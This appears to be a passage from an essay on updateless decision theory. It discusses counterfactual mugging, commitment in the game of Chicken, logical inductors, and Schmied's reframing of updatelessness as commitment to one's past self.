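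Demski suggests that the agent could guess from experience that the question is hard. The participant replies that the agent could then think for a short, fixed time, choose the program that looks best for the problem, and run it. The chosen program should calculate the digit of pi before betting if someone offers a bet on it, and should pay if the problem is counterfactual mugging. But Demski points out that an agent that stops thinking too early may choose a terrible program, and one that thinks for too long will know the answer and refuse to pay.

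The earlier standpoint also has to include a view about how the predictor picked the question. A predictor might search for false statements that look plausible, offer $1,000 if each is true, and then ask for $100 because it is false. Someone who gave each statement even odds would expect the policy of paying to earn $450 per statement, but would lose $100 every time. If the predictor is as likely to pick a true statement as a false one, the same policy does earn $450 on average. Demski and another participant end up agreeing in their exchange that the first kind of predictor doesn't deserve the money. An agent that forgets everything it knows about predictors can't tell the two kinds apart.

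### Gains for the agent and gains for someone else it might have been

Demski's post separates two reasons for ignoring what you know. In *all-upside* cases, ignoring it leaves the agent better off in the situation it is actually in. His example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to simulate the predictor. If the agent simulates the predictor to learn its prediction and then takes both boxes, a predictor that foresees this will leave the opaque box empty. An agent that would take only the opaque box whatever the simulation showed gets the million.

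Counterfactual mugging is a *mixed-upside* case. The agent that pays loses $100, and the benefit goes to a possible version of itself that it no longer believes exists. Whether this is a good trade depends entirely on the prior. In the table for the hundred-digit number, the same policy gains $64 from one standpoint and loses $56 from another.

Demski thinks an agent might need separate methods for all-upside and mixed-upside cases. It can handle all-upside cases without choosing a special standpoint, because the better policy wins however the odds shift. Mixed-upside cases require messier compromises. Parfit's hitchhiker, one of the defenders' most persuasive examples, ends up alive and $1,000 poorer instead of dead. The distinction is useful for the reflective test because someone could accept the defenders' conclusion in cases like his and still refuse to pay when the million, the rescue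 or the prize has already become impossible.

A participant objects that reflective consistency requires a theory to be fully updateless. If someone offers an agent the chance today to become one that pays in tomorrow's mugging, ordinary expected utility theory tells it to accept. The participant concludes that studying other theories is a waste of time, because a program that can rewrite itself won't keep them for long. Demski replies that updatelessness, as first conceived, may be incompatible with a good theory of mathematical uncertainty. If so, the right theory may have to be reflectively consistent without being fully updateless in mixed-upside cases. Or, he says, "perhaps we will have to give up reflective consistency" and look for another way to get what people wanted from it.

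The objection also proves less than it seems to. The agent that accepts today's offer uses today's beliefs about tomorrow's coin, which gives it a reason to bind its future choices but no reason to act on beliefs it abandoned years ago.

In *Reflective Bayesianism*, Demski finds a fault in the usual argument that updateless agents approve of themselves. The argument is that an updateless agent picks the policy that is best by its prior, so no other policy can look better to it and it never wants to change. This holds for an agent that can do every calculation at once. A limited agent may not know what it will do, and might prefer to bind itself to a decent policy rather than remain uncertain. It may also expect a program that thinks for longer to choose better, even though it can't predict the choice, just as someone can trust a program to factor a large number without knowing the answer.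 So a limited updateless agent can prefer to replace itself with one that thinks for longer and follows a completely different policy, in which case it fails the test of self-approval that was supposed to support updatelessness.

### Committing before you think

Soto argues that updateless choice replaces one strategic problem with another. An agent that lets its later choices depend on what it learns can adapt to its situation, but others can exploit how it adapts. If the agent fixes its choices in advance, it avoids this but gives up the benefits of learning.

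He illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. Suppose that if only one swerves, he or she gets nothing and the other wins $10. If both swerve, they get $5 each, and if they crash, they lose $100 each. A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve whenever the other goes straight. If the other driver knows this, he goes straight, and she gets nothing. So she considers committing to go straight. If she has credence 0.95 that he will notice and swerve, the commitment has an expected value of 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50. But if he starts with the same beliefs and reasons in the same way, he also commits to go straight, and they crash.

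She can lose her advantage by merely *thinking* about what he is likely to do, as well as by waiting to see what he does. She may conclude that he will go straight, and then she will want to swerve. So she has a reason to commit herself before thinking much at all, when her beliefs are least reliable.

Soto argues that learning everything and then deciding which information to use only moves the problem to that later decision. If a driver's way of deciding depends on what she has learned, the other driver can exploit that too. If it doesn't, she has chosen in advance and isn't using the information.

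Yudkowsky objects in the replies that updateless agents don't refuse to learn things. They respond to each new fact as their past self would have wanted, so they should never need to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent punishes them for knowing something, at a loss to itself. Soto agrees that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes, but says it must decide in advance which of its later choices will depend on what it learns, and no rule for deciding this works for every prior. Yudkowsky is right that the drivers needn't avoid information, but they may still crash, because two updateless agents with different priors may make commitments that clash.

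Another participant suggests a way to discourage bullies. If the other driver has committed himself to going straight, she should sometimes go straight too, just often enough to make him wish they had both swerved. With these payoffs, 5 per cent of the time is enough, because he then expects 0.95 × $10 − 0.05 × $100 = $4.50, less than the $5 he would get if both swerved. Soto replies that the other driver may have a different idea of what is fair, and may punish people whose idea is too far from his own. Whether her threat works depends on what he believes, and she has to decide on it before she knows what that is.

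Another proposal is that an agent should update on calculations but not on observations. Such an agent would pay when an ordinary coin lands tails, but refuse once it had worked out the digit of pi. It would never have a reason to avoid thinking, but the participant who suggests the proposal accepts that the agent will lose money in muggings that depend on mathematics. Soto doubts that we can always separate what an agent calculates from what it observes, and he worries that others may exploit an agent that updates on its own thoughts. Unlike most versions of updateless choice, the proposal gives a definite answer about which standpoint to use, but the agent would sometimes pay to be different, so it isn't fully reflectively consistent.

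### The losses a limited reasoner can't avoid

If you don't know whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, you might pay $0.50 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is odd. The digit is even, so the ticket couldn't have paid in any possible circumstances, and you have suffered a sure loss on a single bet. If suffering a sure loss always showed irrationality, then anyone who bet on the answer to a sum and got it wrong would be irrational.

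Garrabrant and colleagues therefore propose a weaker standard. They treat a reasoner's credences as prices in a market. Each mathematical sentence has a share worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and a reasoner with credence 0.5 will buy or sell the share for $0.50. Over time, a slow process proves theorems and the reasoner adjusts its prices. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits against it while risking only a limited amount. A strategy is efficient if its daily computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days that have passed.

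Suppose a reasoner always prices shares in "the nth digit of pi is a 7" at $0.20. About one digit in ten is a 7, so a trader who keeps selling these shares makes an average of $0.10 on each. If he stakes only a small part of his funds at a time, his profits grow without limit while his risk stays fixed. The reasoner has to lower its price to about $0.10 to meet the standard. But a single bad bet on the trillionth digit doesn't violate the standard, even though the loss was certain, because the trader can't make unlimited profits from one mistake.

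*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter presentation of the idea, states the main theorem that for any such process of proving theorems, a computable series of credences meets the standard. Garrabrant and colleagues also show that these credences obey the axioms of probability in the limit, and that the reasoner often learns mathematical patterns long before it can prove them.

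On the reading that goes back to Ramsey, a sure loss exposes a conflict that the agent could have found by thinking. A limited reasoner can't find every conflict, so its losses count against it only if they follow a pattern that someone with limited resources could detect and keep exploiting. Weinstein allowed people who occasionally abandon their models to suffer sure losses up to a limit. The standard for limited reasoners is more lenient. It allows any finite total loss, so it gives little guidance on how to bet at any particular time.

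Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their guarantees hold in the limit or with poor bounds on how long they take, and they call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It also doesn't make decisions. The lack of early guarantees is a particular problem for updateless choice, because an updateless agent built on a logical inductor would have to choose its policies using the inductor's earliest credences. An inductor's credences can be bad for a long time, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones.

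### Keeping a commitment to your past self

Some of the dispute may come from treating updatelessness as a theory of rational choice. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, keeps the updateless recommendations but bases them on cooperation with your past self, as in his treatment of Parfit's hitchhiker. He thinks you should make one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier.

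He tests this on his simplified version of a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. You have to take one of two transparent boxes. If you take the right-hand box, your living room will be covered in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A predictor that is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box. If it had expected you to take the left-hand box, it would have put nothing in it.

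Before the prediction, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning to death, while a policy of taking the right-hand box almost certainly means spending hours on cleaning. The first policy is better unless death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. *Functional decision theory*, a family of views that includes updateless choice, therefore implies that you should take the left-hand box even when it contains the bomb. MacAskill thinks this refutes the theory, and Schwarz calls it insane. Schmied thinks that someone who had made the general commitment might take the box out of loyalty to their past self, while knowing it was the worse choice.

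This makes the recommendation easier to understand, but it's still hard to believe that anyone should follow it. A person looking at the bomb knows that if they take the left-hand box, the prediction was wrong. The tiny probability that made the policy attractive applied at an earlier standpoint, before they could see the bomb.

If updateless choice is read as commitment, a plan can be judged by the beliefs you held when you made the commitment. Schmied thinks human beings can commit today, using today's beliefs, without much loss, since hardly anyone has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter what they were like before. But his general commitment also covers situations you haven't foreseen, and for those you need to know which beliefs to use in judging whether a commitment "would have been good". He leaves those details for later work.

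A reader proposes judging a plan from just before you learned that you would face the problem. In XOR blackmail, that means before the letter arrived but after termites could have got into the house. This rule is sensible for most of the familiar cases, but it doesn't help with the hundred-digit number, because you can learn what the problem is and still have any amount of arithmetic left to do.

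Dai objects for a different reason in the replies to *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*. Until we have ruled out the simpler view that we should do what is rational at all times, he doesn't want to concede that we should make our future selves irrational. Schmied answers that rationality might have two sides, one for choices and one for commitments. Another reader compares this to the difference between judging an act by its consequences and judging the rule behind it, and concludes that the best decision procedure needn't always produce the rational act.

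Schmied rejects that conclusion and doesn't think his own reframing ultimately works. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, a series of posts that starts from the commitment view, he argues that updateless choice fully makes sense only if certain claims about what exists are true, and that they are true. One such claim would be that the person looking at the bomb is probably not in a real situation. A time-slice theorist like DiGiovanni denies that any earlier standpoint has authority over a present choice, and can accept the commitment view only as advice about which commitments to set up in advance.
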